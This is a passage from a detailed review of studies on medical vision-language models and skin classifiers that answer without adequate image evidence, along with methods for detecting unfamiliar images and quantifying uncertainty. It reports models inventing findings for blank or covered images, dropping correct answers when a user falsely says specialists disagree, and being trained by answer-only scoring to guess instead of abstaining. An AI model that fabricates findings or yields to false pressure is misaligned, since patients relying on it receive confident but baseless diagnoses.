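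*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 19,004 image-question pairs. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest had a blank image, an unrelated one, or a wrong one of the same general kind. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 answered about 97% of the questions that lacked a suitable image without expressing doubt, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76%. When the prompt required the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted only 24% of these pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 only 15%.

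The higher figures are probably overestimates, because Miah and colleagues used an automated judge that looked only for expressions of doubt. A reply that correctly described the wrong picture still counted as a mirage. When Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge of this design with human labels, people agreed with only 48% of the mirages it flagged. The drop is still too large to dismiss, and it suggests that these models can often recognise an unsuitable image but don't act on it unless the prompt makes them check.

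Ben-Levi and colleagues think mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer from the wording alone, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. They kept the image the same and reworded questions slightly until a model gave a mirage-like answer to one version but not to another. They labeled answers indirectly, counting one as mirage-like if the model gave much the same answer without the image. In two open models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell the two cases apart in 96% to 97% of pairs on radiology questions. There was no such signal in the vision encoder, as expected, because the encoder processes the same picture however the question is worded. The two mechanisms remain a hypothesis.

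### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Companies often cite benchmark scores as evidence that their models understand images. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, three of them medical, with and without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. The share ranged from 60% to 99% between benchmarks, and medical benchmarks were near the top of that range.

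Part of the accuracy that models keep without images is luck. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that is right 75% of the time with images would keep two thirds of its score by guessing at random. The average also hides differences between models. Counts elsewhere in the paper imply that on MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical exam questions with five options, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy without images and Gemini 3 Pro kept 49%. Gemini was right on 38% of the questions without images and 78% with them, so the images clearly helped.

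To show how much a model can answer from text alone, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, which would be useless for a new patient. Benchmark designers can remove many of the questions that such a model answers correctly.

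GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it answered as if an image were present. On one benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model proceeds as if it has an image, it draws on cues that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the instruction to guess makes the model reason less carefully. Either way, asking a model to guess is a poor test of whether a question needs its picture.

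### A better encoder than the complete model

A September 2026 study on skin, *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, comes closer to the case of a user with a real photograph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Google's complete MedGemma-4B model, which has about four billion parameters, with its vision encoder, MedSigLIP, working alone.

The encoder can make a diagnosis without the language model because its training matched images with text. It converts the photo and each disease name on a list into numbers, then picks the name whose numbers are closest to the photo's. Both systems chose from the same list, and neither had any labelled examples from the test collections. The last column shows MedGemma's accuracy when prompted to describe the lesion's location, type, shape, colour and texture before choosing.

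| Collection | Encoder alone | MedGemma, direct answer | MedGemma, description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (skin growths) | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| eSkinHealth (tropical skin diseases) | 27% | 13% | 30% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (20 diseases) | 28% | 17% | 25% |
| PAD-UFES-20 (six kinds of lesion) | 55% | 46–47% | 62% |

The encoder alone scored 10.26 percentage points higher than the complete model on average. Prompting the model to describe the image before answering raised its score above the encoder's on three of the four collections. That prompt added no information about the lesion, so the information needed for the extra correct answers must already have been in the encoder's output, and the model did not use it when prompted to answer directly.

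Wang and colleagues then covered the lesion in 200 images. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, typically basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and explained its diagnoses. It also misdiagnosed an uncovered picture of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as the same cancer and described a "pearly or waxy" surface that the picture did not show. When the prompt asked for a description first, MedGemma declined to diagnose 72% of the covered images, up from 12%.

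The direct prompt pushed the model towards choosing a disease by listing only diseases and asking for the most likely one. The lack of a "cannot tell" option can't explain the difference between the two prompts' results, because the description prompt lacked one too. More importantly, the study doesn't report how often the model abstained on uncovered images. The model's accuracy rose on those images, so it didn't abstain on all of them, but it may still have abstained on some usable photos.

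Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the language model's attention went to the image while it wrote. Attention is the set of weights that determine how strongly each earlier item influences the next word. On Fitzpatrick17k, the image received 2.85% with the direct prompt and 3.98% with the description prompt. This is weak evidence about whether the diagnosis relied on the image, because the figures are averages over the whole reply, and a description naturally draws on the picture more than a disease name does. The researchers say that proving the model relied on the image would take further experiments.

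### What a small open model can show

Four billion parameters is small by current standards, and the 88% is not direct evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Researchers use models like MedGemma because they can examine their internal components. Outsiders can't run a commercial assistant's vision encoder separately or read its attention weights, so they can't measure an encoder gap.

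The study shows that a model can have useful visual information and still answer without using it. The problem seems to extend beyond MedGemma. SkinVL, a dermatology model with a different design, also did worse than a simple classifier trained on the output of SkinVL's own encoder. Describing the image before answering improved accuracy in three other models with three to four billion parameters, though sometimes by less than one point.

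Larger models make some of these errors less often. Ahmed and colleagues gave blank or wrong images to three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The 7-billion-parameter version produced mirages for 45% of them, the 32-billion version for 39% and the 72-billion version for 28%. Larger models also respond better to prompts that make them check the image. In the test by Miah and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B, a general model from the same family as MedGemma, still accepted 81% of the unsuitable images after being told to classify them, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.8. A leading assistant would therefore probably do better than MedGemma on covered lesions, but that test has yet to be published.

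### When text contradicts the image

A user's words can also outweigh the image. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) had models classify 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with text from each patient's records. They then replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, or kept the text and replaced the X-ray.

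| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% |
| Text from an opposite case | 18% | 17% |
| X-ray from an opposite case | 82% | 82% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |

(In the third row, the correct answer is still the one for the original patient.)

A model that ignored the X-ray and always followed the text would score 83% with matching text and 17% with opposite text, and both models scored almost exactly that. They could still read the X-rays to some extent, since they were right about two thirds of the time when given no text.

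Deferring to the text is sometimes reasonable. If a radiologist has written that a lung is abnormal, a reader who is right only 67% of the time should usually defer. But a user who writes "my eczema is back" doesn't have a radiologist's expertise, and this study didn't test whether models give such statements less weight. In the Yale consultations, GPT-4.1 missed some skin diagnoses with a referral note that it had gotten right without one. Irrelevant text is less of a problem, at least for the strongest models. Adding five unrelated medical reports lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%.

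### Unusual anatomy

Models can answer from expectation rather than from the image, even when the question is neutral. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with simple questions, such as how many fingers a hand has, on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one.

Models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on anatomical variants. GPT-5 fell from 80% to 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 81% to 26%, while three medical students fell only from 91% to 83%. The models often gave the answer that fits typical anatomy. They counted five fingers on 74% of the hands that had more, and two kidneys in 96% of the images with a fused kidney. When leading models could answer "Unsure," they did so for only 2.5% of the variants, slightly less often than for typical images.

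Most attempts to fix this had little effect. Accuracy on the variants was 25% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 26% for one more than a hundred times larger. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. Warning the models about rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of eight models and lowered it for the eighth. When a prompt wrongly suggested unusual anatomy, models began to fail on typical images.

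Mayer and colleagues can't say where the failure arises. The encoder's output separated typical from unusual images only weakly, so some of the evidence may never have reached the language model in usable form. In the MedGemma study, by contrast, describing the image before answering recovered much of the missing accuracy. The Mayer benchmark also tests counting and locating body parts rather than diagnosing disease. A similar problem could affect melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment, but the benchmark doesn't cover them.

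### Asking "are you sure?"

A cautious user might challenge a diagnosis to see whether the assistant stands by it. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such a challenge reveals if an answer depends on the image. An unnamed leading commercial model answered 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, once with the real image and once with a blank white one. The instructions allowed it to abstain if the image was missing or unreadable.

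The researchers then applied pressure for ten turns, either by simply asking "are you sure?" with a request to reconsider or by falsely claiming that three specialists agreed on a different answer.

| Answer changed after the first challenge | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

When challenged with simple doubt, the model changed answers based on a blank image no more often than answers based on the real one, and if anything slightly less often. It gave way to the invented specialists almost every time, so any difference between the two conditions would have been hard to detect. A second model was much firmer, but it also changed its answers at similar rates with the image (34%) and without it (37%). Firmness seems to depend on the model and the kind of challenge, and users can't reliably judge from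 it whether an answer is based on visual evidence.

The first model flagged the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions but still answered 29 of those. The few times it abstained at first, it answered when pressed. In one exchange about a heart tracing, it correctly described the image as empty. When asked whether it was sure, it reported an irregular heartbeat. Two turns later, its reply described this finding as possibly imagined, and then it picked another answer.

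The exam questions limit what the study can show. The model could answer 38 of the 60 correctly from the text alone, and only four clearly needed the image. The researchers counted changed answers only on questions that the model had got right at the start, so almost any change had to be from right to wrong, as 99 of 100 were.

### Why guessing pays

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that is only 20% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead cost c points, answering would pay only when:

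probability of being right > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, but if the penalty is nine points, it should be more than 90% sure. A benchmark for skin photos could set a higher penalty for missing a melanoma than for misnaming a harmless rash.

Instructions can rule out abstention. For five of their six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer". The scoring in the DDI test of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave no credit for declining, and neither assistant refused any request. A company that uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to favour the one that guesses. Companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much this influences commercial assistants.

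Ahmed and colleagues provide direct evidence from an open model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They trained it further on ordinary questions, each with the right image and a correct answer. This training, which rewarded only answers, raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 56% but left it almost unable to decline, as its mirage rate on blank or wrong images rose from 45% to 96%.

Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left its rate of answering without adequate visual evidence at 77%. The rate fell to 6% when the training included blank and wrong images with "I can't answer" as the correct reply. However, the model then also declined to answer for 22% of the valid images, up from 2%. Blurring the valid images made it decline more often, up to 75% of the time. That could be useful for bad phone photos, but the researchers don't report whether the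 images it declined were the ones it would have got wrong.

A two-stage version of the method lowered the mirage rate in all ten models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The hardest inputs were wrong images of the right kind. In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 24% of these still produced a mirage, compared with less than 1% of blank images. For a skin app, the equivalent would be a clear photograph of the wrong mole.

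### Disappearing disclaimers

Many models stopped adding a general warning while they were still answering without adequate evidence. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) submitted 500 skin images, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 written medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The prompt for the skin images was "What does this image of my skin mean?"

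A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. For written questions, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The last figure doesn't match the paper's own results. On skin images, the 2025 disclaimer rates were 0% for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average for these four models across all three kinds of image was about 10%, so it roughly halved. It stayed that high because Gemini still added many disclaimers, while the other three models had almost stopped adding them. The models tested also differed from year to year, and all the replies came through programming interfaces,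 so chat apps may have added warnings of their own.

One reply to these findings is that little was lost, because a disclaimer on every answer says nothing about a particular image. Bayes' rule supports this:

odds that the answer is wrong, given a warning = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the warning ÷ share of right answers with it)

A warning has to be selective to be useful. If every answer has the same disclaimer, it is equally common on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change the odds that a given answer is wrong. Suppose instead, using invented percentages, that an assistant reports a photo as too blurred in 60% of the cases it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. If 30% of its answers are wrong overall, an answer with that warning has a 72% chance of being wrong.

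A new user can still learn from a standard disclaimer that the assistant makes mistakes and is no substitute for a doctor. That might lead someone with a falsely reassuring answer to get a mole checked, though Sharma and colleagues did not test how people respond. Models added the old disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as malignant lesions, than to low-risk ones. The disclaimers may therefore carry some information about how serious a case is, but this doesn't show that they singled out wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether models drop their disclaimers when they are confident but mistaken.

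## Confidence scores and detectors for unfamiliar images

Developers can use a classifier's internal numbers to score how doubtful each answer is and withhold the most doubtful ones, but no score tested so far does this reliably. Detectors can be good at flagging pictures that are obviously out of place, although a skin disease missing from the training data is much harder to detect. In a 2021 Google study of this problem, the best system rated a random image of a rare disease as more unfamiliar than a random image of a common one 83% of the time. Simpler methods did so about 70% of the time.

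### A shoe and an unseen disease

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means deciding whether an input is of a kind the model was not trained on. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes the general method of computing a score s(x) for image x and flagging the image if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The app can then *abstain*, or decline to give a diagnosis.

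A photo of a shoe sent to a skin classifier is *far OOD*, because almost everything about it differs from the training images. A photo of a skin disease that was absent from training is *near OOD*. It shows the usual skin, hair and shadows, and only the details of the rash or growth are new. The classifier may not capture those details, because training rewarded only features that separate the diseases on its list. If the new disease looks the same in a photo as a listed one, no detector can distinguish them using the image alone.

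Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, found that a detector can work well on one kind of unfamiliar image and fail on another. They trained a classifier on dermoscopic images, then tested detectors on ordinary camera photos of skin and on dermoscopic images of two lesion types left out of training. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector that looked for unusual activity throughout the network had an AUC of 0.91 on the camera photos but only 0.48 and 0.40 on the unseen lesion types. The classifier's plain confidence score did worse on the camera photos (0.74) but much better on the unseen lesion types (0.81 and 0.73).

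### What each score measures

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw number z for each label, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The simplest confidence score, *maximum softmax probability*, is the probability the classifier assigns to its top label. It needs only one run of the classifier, but it depends only on the differences between the labels' raw scores (logits). Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first label a probability of 94%, and so do −6, −9 and −10. If low raw scores mean that the image fits none of the labels, the softmax probability doesn't reflect this.

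*Predictive entropy* uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

H(x) = −Σ p(c|x) log₂ p(c|x)

Probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.92 bits, while 80%, 20% and 0% have an entropy of 0.72 bits, although the maximum probability is the same in both. With only two labels, entropy ranks images exactly as the maximum probability does, so it adds no information. Entropy also can't recover information lost in the softmax step.

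An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. *Monte Carlo dropout* is a cheaper imitation that runs one network several times, switching off random parts of it each time. Both methods average the T sets of probabilities:

p̄(c|x) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c|x)

If the runs disagree, the average spreads over several labels and the confidence falls. But networks trained on the same images often make the same mistakes, and then the average confidence is as high as each network's own.

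*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images, none of skin. No score consistently beat maximum softmax probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but not consistently better at detecting their remaining errors. Most of the test images came from the same sources as the training data, so the study covers ordinary mistakes more than unfamiliar images.

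*Mahalanobis distance* avoids softmax. It takes the features f(x), the list of numbers in the network's next-to-last layer, and measures how far they lie from the average μ of each known disease, relative to the usual spread Σ:

D(x) = min over c of √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

An image far from every known disease gets a high score even if one disease is clearly the closest. The spread, Σ, is hard to estimate because with 512 features it contains more than 130,000 different values, and there are few examples of rare diseases to estimate them from. An image of an unseen disease may also get a low score because it is close to a known disease.

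The remaining approach is to train the classifier with an extra "unknown" label, using pictures of diseases outside the main list. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to that label. This works only to the extent that new unfamiliar images resemble the "unknown" examples used in training.

Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, tried a variant that needs no such examples to train the network. Their model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each disease, each with its own threshold, and labels the image unknown if no disease passes. A single threshold would mark too many images of rare diseases as unknown, because these tend to get lower scores even when the classifier is right. The training set had 15,609 moles and only 184 vascular lesions. On a test that included actinic keratosis as the unseen disease,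 the model was right 65% of the time, or 58% when each class counted equally. But the researchers tuned the thresholds on other images of actinic keratosis, so the disease was not entirely new to the system.

### Google's test on 199 rare diseases

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, avoided that problem by using different rare diseases for training, tuning and testing. They had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took up to six photos per case with ordinary cameras. They counted the 26 diseases with at least 100 cases as common and the other 199 as rare. They put 68 rare diseases in the training set, 66 in the validation set and 65 in the test set. The test set had 1,192 cases of common diseases and 937 cases of rare diseases that the classifier had never seen.

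Instead of one "unknown" label, they gave each of the 68 rare training diseases its own label. The score for unfamiliarity is the sum of their probabilities:

p(rare|x) = Σ p(c|x), over the 68 rare labels

They then trained the network with a *hierarchical outlier loss*, which penalises it both for choosing the wrong disease and for choosing the wrong group (common or rare):

L = −log p(disease|x) − λ log p(group|x)

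Suppose a training photo shows a rare disease, and the network gives 10% to the right label and 50% to the other rare labels. The first penalty is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The second is only −ln 0.6 = 0.51, because the rare labels together get 60%. In the test, none of the 68 labels can be correct, but their total probability can still be high.

| Method | AUC, rare against common | Accuracy on common diseases |
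|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| One "unknown" label | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare labels, no group penalty | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 rare labels, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| 68 rare labels, λ = 1 | 0.713 | 50.5% |
| Best ensemble of five networks | 0.830 | 76.3% |

Most of the improvement for a single network came from training on rare diseases and giving each its own label. The group penalty added 0.011, about as much as the results varied between training runs, and a heavy penalty made the diagnoses much less accurate. Including more kinds of rare disease in training also raised the AUC, but by less each time, from 0.731 with 17 diseases to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68.

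The best ensemble combined three networks pretrained on a huge collection of everyday images with two pretrained on unlabelled skin photos. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it still misclassified 61% of the other.

Roy and colleagues also compared it with a simpler ensemble on each skin type:

| Fitzpatrick type | Common cases | Rare cases | AUC, simpler ensemble | AUC, best ensemble |
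|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 209 | 127 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| III | 364 | 249 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| IV | 333 | 215 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| V–VI | 28 | 18 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The 0.94 for the darkest skin is based on only 46 cases and is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the true value could be close to that for the other groups. Kim and colleagues also found that most of their detectors picked out unfamiliar images better on dark skin, but they had only 19 dark-skin images of the unseen lesion types. They suspect that the classifier treated dark skin itself as unfamiliar because it was trained mostly on light skin. If so, the detector would also flag ordinary moles on dark skin, and an app using it would turn away users with dark skin more often. The study didn't report false alarms by skin tone.

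To weigh the different mistakes, Roy and colleagues assigned each a cost, which a dermatologist checked:

| | System names a common disease | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Disease is common | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Disease is rare | 1 | 0 |

These costs imply a simple rule. If r is the probability that the disease is rare, answering is cheaper on average only when:

probability of being right > (1 + r) ÷ 2

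If r is 20%, the system should answer only when it is more than 60% likely to be right. If r is above a third, it should always abstain, because no chance of being right would be high enough.

The best ensemble had a lower total penalty than the simpler one at every setting, and the penalty was lowest when it abstained on 92% of rare cases. That setting might not suit an app, because rare diseases made up 44% of the test cases but only 22% of the whole collection, and abstaining less works better when rare cases are fewer. The scoring also gives a missed melanoma the same penalty as a misnamed harmless rash.

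### Measuring silent failures

A detector's AUC measures how well it sorts images, but a user also needs the classifier to be right on the images it answers. The *risk-coverage curve* combines the two. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, researchers rank the cases by confidence and calculate the risk for the most confident case alone, then for the top two, and so on. The *AURC* (area under the risk-coverage curve) is the average of these risks, so a lower AURC is better.

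In the invented example below, a classifier makes the same three errors in ten cases, but two confidence scores rank the cases differently.

| Cases answered | Score A, next answer | Risk | Score B, next answer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | wrong | 100% |
| 2 | right | 0% | right | 50% |
| 3 | right | 0% | right | 33% |
| 4 | right | 0% | right | 25% |
| 5 | right | 0% | right | 20% |
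| 6 | right | 0% | right | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 14% | right | 14% |
| 8 | right | 13% | right | 13% |
| 9 | wrong | 22% | wrong | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 30% | wrong | 30% |
| AURC | | 7.9% | | 32.4% |

Moving one error from seventh place to first quadruples the AURC. A random ranking would have an average AURC of 30%, the classifier's overall error rate. Score B is therefore slightly worse than random, even though it ranks the other two errors last.

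The AURC also falls when the classifier itself becomes more accurate. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided it for this reason, because they wanted to compare confidence scores alone. Bungert and colleagues chose it for the same reason, since a silent failure requires both a wrong answer and a failed warning. These are some of their results for dermoscopic images:

| AURC | No shift | Damaged images | New hospital | Unseen lesion subtypes |
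|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.54% | 0.91% | 0.80% | 49.3% |
| ConfidNet | 0.58% | 0.98% | 0.81% | 51.1% |
| DeVries et al. | 0.80% | 1.08% | 0.88% | 45.5% |

No method in the benchmark reliably beat plain softmax across the four kinds of medical image. ConfidNet is an add-on network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true label. DeVries et al.'s method trains the classifier to produce its own confidence value. It did slightly better than softmax on the unseen subtypes and worse in the other columns. It had the best score for one of the two new hospitals and a poor score for the other.

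On the unseen subtypes, about half of the answers were wrong on average across all levels of coverage, so withholding the least confident ones would have given little protection. The 0.54% without shift is less impressive than it looks because much of the data came from the ISIC 2020 collection. Mohseni and colleagues put the malignant share of that collection at 1.8%, so calling every lesion in it benign would be right about 98% of the time.

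Monte Carlo dropout, the best method overall, gave dermoscopy figures identical to softmax's in every column. Dropout seems to have had no effect on that network, so the dermoscopy test provides little evidence about how well the method works.

### Why calibration isn't enough

A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

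ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Catching silent failures depends only on whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, not on whether the confidence values are calibrated. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that give the same answers. The first is calibrated, while the second compresses every confidence value into the range from 90% to 100% without changing the order. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, yet both separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.82. A developer could set a higher threshold for the second model and catch the same errors.

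Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident mistakes, but calibration still matters when a person reads the confidence score. A user who sees "93%" from the second model cannot tell that the answer has only a 30% chance of being right.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of one, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. The developer picks a tolerated miss rate α and sets aside n labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on. In a simple version:

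sᵢ = 1 − p(true label|xᵢ), for each case set aside

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values

list for a new image = every label c with 1 − p(c|x) ≤ q

With 99 cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a rash scored as 55% eczema, 25% psoriasis, 15% ringworm and 5% shingles, the list would be eczema, psoriasis and ringworm.

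The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case and the 99 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new case's value of s is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list.

This argument fails under distribution shift. If blur or an unfamiliar camera lowers the probability of the true diagnosis, s falls in the top ten ranks more than 10% of the time. The list also can never include a disease the classifier has no label for. About 10% of the remote-diagnosis photos that Han and colleagues used to test ModelDerm showed such diseases. On a similar mix, a 90% guarantee would fall to about 81% even if nothing else changed.

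Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found that the conformal prediction guarantee held on tissue slides from the original hospitals but failed on slides from other hospitals. It also failed when they changed the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the other hospitals restored the guarantee. To recalibrate this way, the maker of a consumer app would need confirmed diagnoses for its users' photos.

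The guarantee also applies only to the average hit rate, meaning the share of lists that contain the correct answer. (Papers also call this "coverage", but they use the same word for the share of cases answered.) When Mehrtens and colleagues applied the method to seven kinds of skin lesion, the overall hit rate met its target only because the rate for ordinary moles exceeded it. The rates for all the other classes, including melanoma, fell short. Phone users photograph even more harmless moles, so their overall hit rate would be higher still, with no improvement for melanoma.

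The same can happen with skin tone. In a hypothetical example from Mehrtens and colleagues, hit rates of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients still average above 90% if only 5% of patients are Black. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the standard remedy of calibrating each group separately.

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, tested separate calibration for each skin type on Fitzpatrick17k. With a 90% target, hit rates were already similar across skin types, and separate calibration barely changed their measure of the gap (from 0.026 to 0.024). With a 50% target, the measure fell from 0.059 to 0.045. List lengths became much less equal, with longer lists for types I and VI. The longer lists arguably give a truer picture of how uncertain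 the classifier is about those patients, but are less useful to them. The app would also have to know the user's skin type, and each group needs enough labelled cases, but type VI made up only about 4% of the collection.

Conformal prediction is least useful for a question many users ask, whether a mole is dangerous. With two labels, it can express doubt only by listing both "benign" and "malignant", which doesn't help the user know which is correct. Mehrtens and colleagues found that most lists came to include both labels as the coverage target rose.

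### Detectors for vision-language models

Medical vision-language models can compare an image with written disease names, as MedGemma's encoder does. The standard detector for such models, *maximum concept matching*, applies softmax to the similarities between the image and each name and takes the highest value as its confidence. Like ordinary softmax, it can therefore assign high confidence to an image that matches none of the names.

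Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested it on an eye model that had to recognise healthy retinas and diabetic eye disease. They also tried replacing the disease names with detailed descriptions at several levels, such as the body part and the form of the lesion. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, used the same test for a detector that adds a distance measure. Neither paper's main comparison includes skin images.

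| AUC | Unseen eye diseases | Different type of camera | Everyday photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| With detailed descriptions | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| PROTON | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

An AUC of 0.42 means that pictures from the unfamiliar camera tended to get higher confidence than familiar ones. Detailed descriptions reversed this tendency, but in a model for chest X-rays they lowered the AUC for spotting everyday photos from 0.63 to 0.35. Ju and colleagues found no method that was best for every kind of shift.

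PROTON keeps a running average of the encoder's output for each disease, built from the images that the model classified with at least 70% confidence. It then measures how far each new image lies from the nearest average:

distance = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any disease's average)

The final score combines this distance with the softmax-based score. Distance helped most with the change of camera, raising the AUC for that kind of shift from about 0.45 to 0.90 on chest images and 0.84 on tissue images. It helped much less with unseen eye diseases. Similarly, the detector of Kim and colleagues was good at detecting camera photos but bad at detecting new lesions.

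PROTON also depends on most incoming images being familiar. When only 10% were, its AUC for the camera change fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which is no better than chance. A skin app trained on clinic pictures and released to the public could receive mostly unfamiliar images from the first day.

Other recent detectors use more of the encoder's output. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines visual information at several scales and trains on artificial examples of unknown diseases that resemble known ones. They report better detection than earlier methods on three medical collections. *CLASP* (2026) combines the outputs of several encoder layers. More layers helped on one collection of tissue images, but fewer worked better for unseen diseases on chest X-rays, so a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't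 choose the best number of layers in advance.

These detectors work on the encoder, but an assistant's answer comes from its language model. The natural confidence score for that answer is the probability the language model assigns to the words it writes. Averaging this probability over the words can be misleading. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a text-only model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity". The model gave the first fragment, "Ant", a very low probability, but once that was written, it gave the rest of the term probabilities close to 1. The average was 0.754, which is high for a wrong diagnosis.

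Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight confidence measures on 12 models that answered multiple-choice questions about 1,680 medical images, an eighth of them dermoscopic. For most models, the best measure was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. The AUC of this measure for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B (the most accurate model), 0.64 for GPT-4.1-Mini and 0.58 for MedGemma-4B. Confidence scores tended to be worst where the models were least accurate, which is where a user most needs a warning. GPT-4.1-Mini was right 43% of the time, and its calibration error was about 40 percentage points on every measure. The study didn't include the larger commercial models then available.

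Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which resembles showing a classifier a disease that isn't on its list. Accuracy fell sharply, but the models' uncertainty hardly rose. Uncertainty on the original question did help predict which answers would fail after the change. A tester can use this by asking both versions, but an app that receives a photo of an unlisted disease has only the version without the right answer.

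## How an assistant can ask for a better photo, hedge or decline

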